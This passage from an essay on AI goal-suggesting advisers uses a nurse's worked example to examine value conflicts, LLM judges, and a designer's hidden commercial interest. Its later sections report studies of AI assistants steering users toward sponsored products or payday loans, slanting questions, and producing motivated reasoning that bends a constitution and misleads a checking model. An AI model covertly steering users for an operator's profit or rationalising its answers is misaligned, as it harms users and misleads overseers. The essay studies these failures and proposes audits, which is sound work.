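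The share for methane and high water together is 22% at one step, 2% at ten and practically zero at fifty. The share for a more obscure conflict in the same system settles at 6.2%, so Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that the engineer should deal with the obscure conflict first.

That conclusion is doubtful. By their definition, a sequence counts at step k only if it first reaches the conflict at that step. The share of sequences that count can fall towards zero even when the conflict is almost certain to happen, because most sequences have already reached it before step k.

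For example, suppose Ana's walking group moves to Wednesday evening whenever Saturday is wet, which clashes with her course. If the program treats every sequence of wet and dry Saturdays as equally likely, it gives these figures.

| Week | First clash comes in exactly this week | At least one clash by this week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |

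Ana needs the last column, because the problem seems to shrink if she reads only the middle one. She also needs realistic odds of a wet Saturday. If only one Saturday in ten is wet where she lives, the chance of at least one clash in four weeks is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

A sequence can reach a conflict for the first time only once, so the shares for different steps shouldn't add up to more than 100%. But in a case study of a network protocol, one conflict has a steady share of 37.5% at each step from the second to the sixth, a total of 187.5%. The program must have been counting something other than first occurrences there, so comparing steady shares with falling ones doesn't reliably show which conflict is more likely.

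The idea of a boundary condition is still useful because it suggests a repair. Degiovanni and colleagues mention a known solution for the mine, which is to turn the pump on when the water is high and there is no methane. Ana could likewise adopt the goal of walking with the group every week that it meets on a Saturday.

The full method would be hard to apply to her life. The six case studies each had between two and five goals and background facts, all written in a formal logic of time. The program took up to 12 seconds to find the conflicts, and Degiovanni and colleagues call this stage the bottleneck for larger problems. A suggester could instead have a language model list circumstances in which two goals would conflict, then look up how often the important ones happen.

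### Timing, and the price of breaking a rule

Ana may have enough hours in total but not at the right times. The course might need three consecutive hours on a Wednesday evening, which she couldn't make up from six half-hour gaps between other commitments.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner whose actions take time and can overlap, and the conditions for an action have to hold until it ends. In the paper's example, a software agent plans the response to an earthquake. Building a shelter takes four units of time, during which the area has to stay secure and evacuated, with no new shocks. A suggester could treat Ana's course the same way, with a babysitter as a condition that has to hold for the whole evening.

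Unlike a value test, the planner lets the agent break rules for a penalty. For example, the agent gains 18 points for setting up a survivors' camp and loses 5 points for building a shelter too soon after a shock. If it can only set up the camp by building early, it still gains 18 − 5 = 13 points by doing so. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a rule that would block an important goal.

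Some of the rules in Ana's life can be represented as penalties. If the library charges £2 for a late book, she can decide that finishing an essay is worth £2. There is no set charge for breaking her dinner rule, so the designer would have to invent a penalty. The course scores 0.52. The team-lead post would score 0.53 with a penalty of 0.10, but 0.51 with a penalty of 0.12, so the choice of penalty would determine which option ranks higher. Ana has never said anything that would help the designer choose between 0.10 and 0.12.

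### Values that pass everything or nothing

A filter removes the need to weigh values against each other. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) give each agent a threshold for each of its values. Every possible outcome has a rating on each value, and it passes only if every rating meets the agent's threshold for that value, so a high rating on one value can't make up for a rating that is too low on another. Someone who cares little about the taste of coffee will drink a bad cup, while someone with a high threshold for taste will send it back.

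The planner then excludes any action whose outcome would fail the test. This leaves the acceptable actions without picking the best one, so a suggester can apply the filter first and then score whatever is left.

The basic filter rejects an action only if it creates an unacceptable condition. In one example, two plans reach the same goal, but only one removes an unacceptable condition that existed at the start. The filter allows both because neither creates that condition. Under Ana's rule against borrowing, it would exclude a new loan but allow an old overdraft to remain. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which an action that starts from an unacceptable condition has to remove it. That version might suit someone who values being free of debt. Ana should choose between the two versions, because "never borrow" could mean either.

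The filter lets through any outcome that has no rating. This is convenient in the formal system, where most facts are irrelevant to most values, but it also means that a value nobody can apply excludes nothing. Very strict values have the opposite effect, as these versions of Ana's first value show.

| How the record states the value | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|
| "Family matters to me", with no ratings | All four |
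| Home for dinner on at least four weekdays | Course, walking group, certificate |
| Home for dinner on all five weekdays | Walking group, certificate |
| Home for dinner on all five weekdays, and every free hour with the family | None |

A vague value is harder to notice than a test that every candidate fails, because the suggestions look normal. The designer can check for vagueness by adding a few goals that Ana would obviously reject, such as a job on an oil rig when the value is "family matters to me". If the value doesn't exclude that job, it isn't limiting the suggestions.

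A value may never have excluded a candidate because the proposer read the record and avoided bad goals, so a lack of exclusions doesn't prove that the value is vague. A strict value may also be exactly what the agent means. A monk may want a rule that excludes nearly everything, and a suggester that loosened it to produce a longer list would be working against him. If no candidate passes, the suggester should name the rule that excluded the most candidates and ask whether it has any exceptions.

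Wyner and colleagues implemented the filter in Prolog and ran it on small examples of their own. Those examples include the ratings, but a suggester would have to estimate them, and errors in its estimates would carry over into the result.

### When values conflict with each other

Values can also be reasonable individually but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose Ana's record has a third value, paying her share when her parents need help. In January their boiler breaks, and her share of the cost is more than she has saved. Every candidate fails, because a loan would break her rule against borrowing, evening agency shifts would break her dinner rule, and doing neither would leave her unable to pay her share.

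A designer could write the program to settle this conflict without telling Ana. It could rank the three values, set a penalty for violating each, or relax the one recorded with the lowest confidence. Each method would produce a sensible-looking goal with a true explanation, such as "take two agency shifts a week in January, because you want to help your parents". Ana might never learn that the program had set her dinner rule aside.

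The suggester should report the conflict instead of resolving it. Her weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 apply only to her desires, and she has never compared her values with one another. Any choice the suggester made would therefore reflect the designer's ranking, not hers.

Reporting also gives her a chance to correct the record. Her entry on borrowing already notes that nobody has asked her about emergencies. She may decide that a broken boiler in January is an exception, or that three dinners a week would be fine for one month. She may also know something the record doesn't contain, such as that her brother could pay now and let her repay him in the spring, if she doesn't count that as borrowing. The report could be short:

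> I can't find a way to help with the boiler without breaking one of your rules. A loan would break your rule from 3 March, "never borrow money". Evening shifts would leave you with three dinners a week at home in January. Does either rule have an exception here, or is there another way to pay?

Settling some conflicts automatically spares people decisions, which is partly why they use a suggester. Otherwise, someone with ten recorded values could face a question about every candidate. Ana may also have no answer to such a question. If the suggester presses her, she may make up a ranking on a bad evening, and it could still be in her record a year later.

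The suggester can reduce these burdens by reporting only conflicts that change which candidates survive. If a loan and a family gift would both pay for the boiler, and the gift breaks none of her values, the suggester can drop the loan without reporting a conflict. It should also accept "I don't know" as an answer. It should record any exception for this case alone, because her decision about the boiler doesn't show what she thinks about borrowing for a car.

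Some agents can't stop and ask. For example, a program that manages a budget overnight may have to act before anyone is awake. It could choose the option that is easiest to reverse and leave a note about the conflict for the person in charge. In a charity, different people may be responsible for the values that clash. If the charter promises help to everyone in the county and the finance policy requires three months of reserves, a program that favours the reserves without telling anyone has made a decision that the trustees should make.

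### How well goals fit together

Goals that pass every test may still be unrelated to one another. Thagard and Millgram's theory treats good decisions as a matter of fit, or coherence. *Inference to the Best Plan* (Thagard and Millgram, 1995) opens with a story about Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard, who dismisses a friend's suggestion that he calculate his expected utility because this decision is serious.

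According to the theory, people choose whole plans and adjust their goals while they are choosing. It has six principles.

1. Coherence works in both directions. If an action fits a goal, the goal fits the action.
2. Actions that together help achieve a goal fit that goal and one another, but they fit less well the more of them the goal requires.
3. Things that are impossible or difficult to do together fit badly.
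4. Some goals matter for their own sake.
5. The fit between an action and a goal depends on factual beliefs, such as whether people at elite universities are happier.
6. People decide by judging how well the whole set of actions and goals fits together.

A program called DECO turns these principles into a network with a unit for each action and goal. Links are positive between units for compatible actions or goals and negative between units for incompatible ones. Another unit, which is always active, sends activation to the goals that matter for their own sake. The program repeatedly adjusts the units' activations, which range from −1 to 1, until they stabilize, usually in fewer than 100 rounds. It then accepts the actions and goals with activations above zero and rejects those with activations below zero.

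Howard has three equally important basic goals: advancing science, his family's happiness and his own happiness. Moving would help with prestige, salary, excitement and an intellectual environment. Staying would help keep him and his family comfortable. DECO chooses the move and reduces the importance of his own comfort, which partly conflicts with excitement.

If the designer marks both kinds of comfort as mattering for their own sake, DECO chooses to stay. Thagard and Millgram argue that the pattern of links matters more than exact numbers, which people rarely know. But the designer also chooses the links. Moving has four benefits on the list and staying has two, and a designer who split "comfort for family" into schools, friends and a familiar house might well get a different answer.

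DECO can revise goals, which is a risk in a suggester. If the dinner rule were one more unit in Ana's network, it would compete with the team-lead post, which income and recognition support, and the program might resolve the conflict by making dinner less important. Thagard and Millgram accept that even basic goals can be rejected. People do revise their values this way, but a program shouldn't do it for them. A suggester should apply Ana's limits first and use coherence only to compare the sets that pass.

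Coherence is most useful for finding goals that connect other goals. Thagard and Millgram describe an academic who feels torn between teaching and research and decides to write a book based on a course. The book helps with both, so they compete less. Means can also suggest ends, as when someone who already runs every day decides to enter a marathon. DECO can't generate the idea of the book or the marathon, but it can show that adding one improves coherence.

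Ana's course and walking group have little to do with each other. A language model might propose that she start a monthly walk for people with diabetes, who often need help with foot wounds. She would use what she learned on the course, and the walk could bring the group new members. The sum of 0.88 doesn't include this benefit, because each goal is scored separately.

Psychologists have measured this kind of fit in people's own goals. Sheldon and Kasser (1995) distinguished vertical coherence, where everyday goals help achieve longer-term ones, from horizontal coherence, where everyday goals help one another. *Components and correlates of personality coherence* (Fournier, 2022) associates their work with the idea that a person's goals can share a direction and purpose.

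A suggester could borrow both measures by asking Ana how much the course would help her reach the position she wants in five years (vertical coherence) and whether doing well on it would make the walking group easier or harder to keep up (horizontal coherence). She may know that she comes home from class exhausted and skips things at the weekend, which a count of hours wouldn't show.

A set of goals can score high for coherence without being good. The team-lead post and the leadership certificate support each other very well, but together they would leave Ana with two dinners at home and no time outdoors. Some people want a hobby because it has nothing to do with their work. If the walking group is Ana's escape from nursing, the monthly walk for patients would make her goals more coherent but spoil the group for her.

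### Language models as judges

A program can count dinners, but working out how many dinners a job allows means interpreting the job advertisement. Suggesters will often use a language model for this, and for vaguer questions such as whether a goal fits "family matters to me".

In the 2025 and 2026 trials of GOOD and ValuePlanner, the model judges' scores broadly matched people's judgements. This is encouraging for average scores, but it is weak evidence that a judge will catch individual breaches. A judge can agree with people about which system is better on average and still miss the one goal that breaks Ana's rule.

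Even a fairly accurate judge can let through the wrong goals. Suppose 20 out of 100 candidates break the dinner rule, and the judge catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the others. Two bad candidates and 72 good ones pass, so fewer than 3% of those that pass break the rule. But goals that break it often score well, because evening and night work pays more. If the team-lead post were one of the two, it would rank first on Ana's list.

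The designer can have the model only copy the working hours from the advertisement, then use an ordinary program to count the dinners those hours allow and compare the total with four. Ana can check the copied hours in a few seconds, but she can't easily check a verdict such as "good fit with family values, 8 out of 10". The model may still misread a phrase like "rotating shifts", so it should be able to answer that the advertisement doesn't give enough information.

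To test how reliable the judge is, the designer could write pairs of candidates that differ in only one detail. The verdict should change between four dinners and three, but not when the job sounds more prestigious or the description is warmer. The designer could also give the judge cases that Ana has already decided, and count the breaches it misses separately from the good goals it rejects, because Ana can complain about a bad suggestion but will never know about a good one that the judge removed.

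A value like "family matters to me" can't be checked by counting. Ana might think that working every Saturday fits that value this year but not next year, when her daughter starts playing football. If a model flags a goal as conflicting with such a value, it is better to ask Ana about the goal than to remove it.

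## Checking whether suggestions serve the designer

The firm that runs Ana's suggester also sells the leadership certificate, which passed all four consistency tests. The certificate scores 0.45, below the wound-care course at 0.52. The firm could have the suggester put the certificate first anyway and explain that Ana wants a higher income and recognition. That would be a rationalised suggestion, because the firm's interest would decide the choice and Ana's desires would only justify it afterwards.

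The explanation can be entirely true. The certificate may well raise Ana's pay, and she does want to earn more, but the suggester put it first for another reason.

### Owen Wingrave and the certificate

A more familiar kind of bad advice gets the person's motives wrong. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams uses an example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

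Williams thinks "Owen has a reason to join" can mean two things. On the internal reading, it is true only if joining would serve some motive Owen has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams doubts that any external claim is true. A reason has to be something a person could act on, but an external reason is supposed to hold even when Owen has no motive to act on it, so it can't move him by itself. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to join, he would have a new motive, and the internal claim would then be true too. A defender of external reasons therefore has to say that Owen would reach this belief by deliberating correctly, and Williams can't see which of Owen's motives that deliberation could start from. He says that implying someone in Owen's position is irrational is "bluff".

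Williams's account of a person's motives includes loyalties, projects and habits of judgement as well as desires. He also thinks deliberation can add new motives, as when someone imagines an outcome more vividly and starts to want it. So Ana can have an internal reason to lead a walking group even if the idea never occurred to her. But a false belief doesn't give someone such a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin.

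Suggestions to Ana could go wrong in both ways. "A nurse with your experience owes it to the profession to lead" appeals to a motive that isn't in her record. "This certificate will raise your pay" relies on a false belief, as in the petrol case, if her hospital doesn't pay more for certificates. She can catch these mistakes by asking whether she has the motive and whether the goal would serve it.

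Asking both questions may not expose a rationalised suggestion. Williams notes that people have reason to do many things that they have stronger reasons not to do. Nearly every candidate on a long list serves some desire of Ana's, so the suggester can pick whichever one earns the firm most and still give a true reason for it. But that reason doesn't explain why the suggester picked the certificate over the course.

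A more revealing question is whether the suggester would have proposed the goal if the designer had gained nothing from it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) compares two AI agents that nudge a woman to stand up. One does it because her vital signs suggest a health risk, and the other mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements. Both give her the same advice until the insurer's requirements conflict with her health needs. Likewise, if the certificate were Ana's best option, the firm could profit from it without harming her.

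### How the designer's interest gets in

Suppose the firm adds a hidden bonus of 0.10 to the score of anything it sells.

| Candidate or set | Score | Score with the hidden bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wound-care course | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Certificate | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Course and walking group | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Certificate and walking group | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The certificate now ranks first on its own and is part of the best pair. The suggester still passes every consistency test, because none checks where a score came from. The new pair fits Ana's free time, breaks neither of her values and advances all three desires. It also leaves her two more free hours a week and one more weekday dinner at home than the course and the group do, which the suggester could truthfully mention in its explanation.

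Any bonus above 0.07 would have been enough. A language model that rates goals from short descriptions could easily be wrong by that much, so a bonus of this size would be hard to tell from an unintentional error.

The firm can also get the certificate to the top without adding a bonus.

| Where the interest enters | What the firm does | Why the certificate benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Opens with a menu of "online study", "fitness" and "saving" | The course takes place in person, so it fits none of them |
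| Candidates left out | Omits the course from its catalogue | The certificate has the highest score of the permitted goals that remain |
| Estimates | Enters the course at nine hours a week instead of eight | The course and the walking group no longer fit into 12 hours |
| Training objective | Rewards the model for each sale | The model learns to favour the certificate, though no rule mentions it |

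A designer can't rank the certificate above the course by changing the weights, but can rank it above the walking group. If Ana had given income a weight of 0.3 and time outdoors 0.4, the group would score 0.45 and the certificate 0.39. If the designer swapped those two weights, the certificate would score 0.45 and the group 0.36.

A consultancy that suggests goals to a charity may also favour goals that require a consultant, perhaps without anyone there noticing. People who sell a service often believe in it, so a sincere designer can still rationalise suggestions that serve its own interests.

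*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested another way a designer's interests can affect suggestions, through the choice of question. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but one is much more comfortable and the other is much better on a third feature. The shopping assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about comfort answers "comfort". So does a shopper who cares mainly about the third feature, because she cares more about comfort than battery life. The recommender picks the comfortable pair for both. On Li's scale, that pair is worth 0.525 to the second shopper, and the other pair is worth 0.760 to her.

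Li ran 40 test cases with simulated shoppers who answered honestly. The recommender saw the question and the answer but not which product was sponsored. It chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question designed to leave out the rival's main strength. Compared with the neutral question, the slanted one left 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

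Li also tried a milder instruction, telling the questioning model that the platform benefited from one product but that the model should stay helpful. The model then asked about both strengths in 39 of 40 cases, and the recommender's choices didn't change. The experiment shows that a slanted question can steer an honest recommender, but it gives no evidence that real shopping assistants ask such questions. Li also invented the preferences that determined who was worse off.

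Li also had a language model judge 20 of the slanted conversations. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the shopper had said, including five where she lost more than 0.05. It also judged that the question covered the relevant trade-off in none of the 20. An auditor who only compares a suggestion with the agent's record will miss this kind of steering, because the questions determined what went into the record. If Ana's suggester asked whether recognition mattered more to her than a short commute, and never asked about time outdoors, her honest answer would favour the certificate over the walking group.

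### Evidence of commercial steering

Real people are also easy to steer in conversation, at least when little is at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

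| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

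Accuracy here means the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Persuasion had a much larger effect than putting sponsored books first, which made little difference. For a goal suggester, the wording of an explanation may matter more than the order of the list. Labels didn't reduce the effect of persuasion by a statistically significant amount, so telling Ana "we sell this certificate" seems like weak protection. Persuasion was less effective when the chatbot hid it, but the chatbot still steered far more people than the search engine did.

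Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably no worse on average than the others, and participants who followed the chatbot may have lost very little. A firm that promotes whatever earns it the most has no reason to suggest goals that are as good as the alternatives. Few people, however, would choose a year of study as casually as a free e-book.

Models can also favour a sponsor when they aren't instructed to persuade. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's instructions mention that its website has sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A user asks for a flight to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500–700. Ten models with public weights recommended the expensive flight in 47%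 of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did so in 53%.

In another version, the operator instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described money troubles. The OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, according to a keyword count that Maier and colleagues checked by reading a sample. A user with Ana's rule against borrowing would need a suggester that puts her limits above its operator's instructions.

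These rates depend heavily on details of the set-up. Maier and colleagues once gave the model that judged the answers too little room to finish its reasoning, and measured one rate at 4.7% when the original study implied about 65%. Such differences may also explain why mild incentives mattered for flights but not in Li's experiment.

The effect almost disappeared when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and to zero for the other two. A likely explanation is that a recommendation to pay twice as much is hard to defend directly below a table of prices. Ana could also ask for a table of her options, but it would help her less if the suggester had left out the course, whereas the travel assistant always had both flights to compare.

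A goal suggester can serve its designer without naming a product. It could encourage Ana to see herself as a future manager, and she might buy the certificate months later. Qiu and Mei (2026) argue in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that framing and preference shaping threaten autonomy more than product placement does, because people can't discount an influence they don't perceive. They describe the evidence on framing and preference shaping as fragmentary, so how often these happen is unknown.

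*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) examines the trust that makes such influence possible. The dilemma arises when people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals misaligned with theirs. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the harms. Ana has more reason to trust a goal suggester than a search engine, because the suggester has asked about her family, remembered her answers and ruled out a well-paid job because of her dinner rule. All of this can help her, but it can also make her less likely to question the certificate.

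### Justifications that nobody wrote

A firm might end up with rationalised suggestions even if it forbids them. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it a list of written principles (a "constitution") that favoured the larger payoff, and asked it to reason through them before answering.

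Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the constitution less and less. Its written reasoning also began to bend the principles to fit the answers that the training had favoured. In one example, it dismissed the larger payoff by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to prefer safe options, risky options or compliance with harmful requests. They hadn't rewarded the models for twisting the principles, which the models saw only after training.

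Suppose Ana's firm trains its suggester on certificate sales, then worries about complaints and adds the instruction "recommend only goals that fit the user's values". If the experiment carries over, the suggester may keep recommending certificates and interpret her values in ways that justify them. A precise limit such as her dinner rule would be harder to reinterpret than "family matters to me".

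Howe and Carroll also had the original, untrained version of Llama judge whether the final answer matched the constitution, with and without the reasoning. As training went on, there were more cases in which it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most two of about 60 cases. Anyone who uses a model to check Ana's suggestions should therefore first have it judge the goal against her record without the suggester's explanation, and then look closely at any verdict that changes when the explanation is added.

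Making the suggester print all its reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because the printed steps could match how it reached its answer and still be biased towards the certificate from the start. Howe and Carroll distinguish this kind of motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, where the printed steps don't match how the model reached its answer.

This evidence comes from one small model, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once. Their main prompt had the model state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer afterward. With a stricter prompt, the model followed the principles more often, though in most settings it still did so less as training went on. All the training examples also conflicted with the constitution. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading AI company would train a model that way, and they leave open what would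 happen if only 5% of examples conflicted. A firm that rewarded only sales might come closer to the experiment than a leading AI company would.

### Queloz and Lang on domination

Lang's adviser reasons with users about whether their values have really changed, and Lang presents this co-reasoning as a safeguard against "value hijacking". The philosopher Matthieu Queloz disagrees in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang's paper. He thinks Lang's design neglects the danger that a personal adviser could let a powerful party manipulate its users. Queloz draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, whose "liberalism of fear" puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. On this view, allowing such manipulation is the worst thing an adviser could do.

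Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that outsiders could influence an adviser built to his design only through its most basic assumptions, such as its rules of logic or its theory of how values change. Once the firm has paired the adviser with a user, the adviser takes in information from that user alone, through what he calls a "single intake valve". He suggests that the firm might disclose the basic assumptions. He accepts that checking whether a real product follows the design is a separate and difficult problem.

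The valve is less useful in a goal suggester. A suggester needs outside information about jobs, courses and prices, and the firm can slant that information without touching Ana's data. The valve also closes only after training, so if the firm rewarded the model for sales during training, the model is already biased toward suggesting certificates when Ana first uses it. Lang could fairly answer that neither system fits his design, but then the design doesn't protect Ana until someone can verify that her suggester follows it.

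Queloz also doubts that a person and an adviser can converse as equals. In a dispute about what Ana values, the adviser could reply that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's view is an outlier. She would find it hard to argue with that. Lang agrees that it would be hard and thinks it should be. If 30 friends and relatives gave her the same evidence, or she found the same pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously.

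Neither comparison fits a commercial adviser very well. Thirty friends are unlikely all to gain from the same answer, and Ana can read her whole diary, including the days that don't fit the pattern. A commercial adviser chooses which occasions to count and how to describe them. A firm selling certificates could count the 132 times Ana mentioned her career and omit the 200 times she mentioned the garden. The evidence deserves the weight Lang gives it only if Ana, or someone she trusts, can also see what the adviser left out.

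Their last disagreement is about politics. Queloz warns that personalised advice can turn injustices into private problems of self-improvement. Ana worked ten extra shifts because her ward was short of staff. A suggester might offer her a course in time management, when she and her colleagues could press the hospital to hire more nurses. A hospital that owned the suggester would have an obvious reason to prefer the course. Lang answers that personalisation doesn't favour private solutions over political ones, since a user with political aims would get political suggestions. That seems right for a user who has already recorded such aims, but it doesn't help someone who would have taken up the idea if the suggester had offered it.

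Queloz proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers apply, and designers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised. Lang accepts the first. He supports the second but has reservations about how much democratic control it implies. He resists the third because an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised.

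### Why endorsement can be weak evidence

The firm could also argue that no one else should object to the certificate, because Ana thought about it for a week and endorsed it. Her endorsement is some evidence that the goal suits her, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely she was to endorse a goal that didn't.

Suppose half the goals a suggester might offer would suit Ana. Left to herself, she endorses 90% of those that suit her and 30% of those that don't. If she endorses a goal, the chance that it suits her rises from 50% to

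0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the designer has chosen the questions the agent considers, the alternatives she compares and the language she uses to describe her ambitions. As a result, she also endorses 80% of the goals that don't suit her. Her endorsement then raises the chance that a goal suits her only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. She may have thought just as hard in both cases.

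*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports that participants who helped design AI agents to represent them endorsed the agents' views as their own, even where the agents expressed those views in clearly different ways. Taking part seems to have built trust, though the developers' training decisions still guided much of what the agents produced. Ana's suggester lets her correct every entry in her record. This makes the record more accurate, but it could also make her less critical of what the suggester derives from it.

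Telling people about the steering afterwards doesn't fully restore their judgement. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. They chose again after learning which books had been sponsored. In the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had first kept their book kept it again. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest. They may be right, but an interest that someone else created for money can last after the person learns how it began. Many participants would probably have kept a different book if the chatbot had promoted that one instead.

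The same problem arises with AI. Anthropic has written a constitution describing the kind of entity it wants its language model, Claude, to be. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions on both. If a later version agrees with the constitution, that is good evidence that the training worked but poor evidence that the constitution is right, because the same method might well produce agreement with a worse document.

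Other people shape everyone's judgement. Ana's dinner rule may owe a lot to her parents, and Williams allows that persuasion by others can help someone deliberate well. The firm's influence is more suspect because the firm earns the same fee whether or not the certificate suits her. Her endorsement would be stronger evidence if she gave it after comparing the certificate with alternatives chosen by someone other than the firm.

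### Four tests for a hidden interest

The auditor gives the suggester profiles with different desires and values and checks whether the suggestions change to match. A suggester that recommends a leadership certificate to someone who wants neither money nor recognition fails this check.

This test would miss the hidden bonus in Ana's case, because the suggester would still seem to respond properly to each user. A user who gives time outdoors a weight of 0.6 and the other two desires 0.2 each would correctly see the walking group first, at 0.60. The certificate, the firm's own product, would come second at 0.36, above the course at 0.30. Without the bonus, the course would score at most 0.10 more than the certificate under any weights, so a bonus of 0.10 ensures that the course never ranks above the certificate.

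**Change who owns the favoured option.** The auditor keeps everything about the certificate the same, including its price, and changes only the owner. In an invented trial, an auditor writes 200 profiles and divides them at random into two groups. For the first group, the suggester's data names the designer as the owner of the certificate, and for the second it names an unrelated firm. The certificate ranks first in 38 of the first 100 profiles and in 21 of the other 100, a gap of 17 percentage points. The 95% interval is

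0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 100) = 0.17 ± 0.12

or about 5 to 29 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size, so ownership probably affects the ranking. The size of the effect remains uncertain. It could be small enough to matter to only one user in 20, or large enough to affect more than a quarter of them. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 620 profiles in each group.

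Running every profile both ways would usually be more precise, because each profile then serves as its own comparison. Li did this by switching the sponsor within each case. Suppose designer ownership moves the certificate into first place in 20 of 100 profiles and out of first place in three. The gap is still 17 points, but the interval narrows to about 8 to 26.

The ownership test can't detect a bias that doesn't depend on who is listed as the certificate's owner. A model trained on sales may have learned to favour all short online qualifications because the firm sells them. It would then favour another firm's certificate too, and the figure of 21 would already include the bias. The auditor should also rename the certificate, since a model might recognise the real one even when a different owner is listed. Commissions can have the same effect as ownership, so a firm that owns none of the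 options could pass the test and still earn a fee from every sale. A gap also doesn't show that users got worse goals, because in some of the extra profiles the certificate may have been almost as good as the option it displaced.

The auditor gives the same record to an independently built suggester whose designer has nothing to sell. If that suggester puts the course first, the first firm should explain why its own did not. A single disagreement proves little, because honest estimates can easily differ by 0.07. Differences that nearly always favoured the firm's products over many profiles would be stronger evidence.

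Agreement between the two suggesters is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may use the same language model or course catalogue and so share any slant it has. For example, both could fail to suggest pressing the hospital for more staff because they learned from the same self-improvement advice. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* similarly notes that no single user can see regularities across many agents.

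**An auditor can inspect the omitted candidates.** The suggester keeps a list of every candidate it dropped, with the reason and the score, and the auditor looks for good goals that it removed or ranked too low. This test is the most likely to expose Ana's bonus. If the list gives each candidate's ratings, anyone can see that the course at least matches the certificate on every desire, so no choice of weights would put the certificate first.

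The list doesn't help if the firm altered the ratings or never generated the course as a candidate. To find goals that never made the list, the auditor needs an outside source, such as the hospital's own training programme or the local college's prospectus. Those wouldn't mention the walking group, and no source lists everything a person might do with 12 free hours.

Ana can't run most of these tests, because she can't edit the suggester's data or write hundreds of profiles. But she can ask for a table of her options with the hours, the cost and who earns money from each. If the course is missing from that table, she will probably hear about it only from someone else, such as a colleague who has taken it.

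## Telling advice from manipulation when wants may change

A suggester whose designer has nothing to sell can still change what Ana wants. Suppose she joins the Saturday walking group in April and plans to start the wound-care course in September. By September she cares much less about recognition, so she drops the course. She is happy and tells the suggester its idea was good. She may be right, but her happiness doesn't prove it, because following the suggestion changed the standard she judges it by.

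These invented figures show the difficulty. Income keeps its weight of 0.4 in every row.

| Ana in September | Weight on time outdoors | Weight on recognition | Score for the course | Score for the walking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took up neither goal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Joined the walking group | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Took the course instead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Ana comes to prefer whichever goal she takes up, so anyone who surveyed her in September would count either suggestion as a success.

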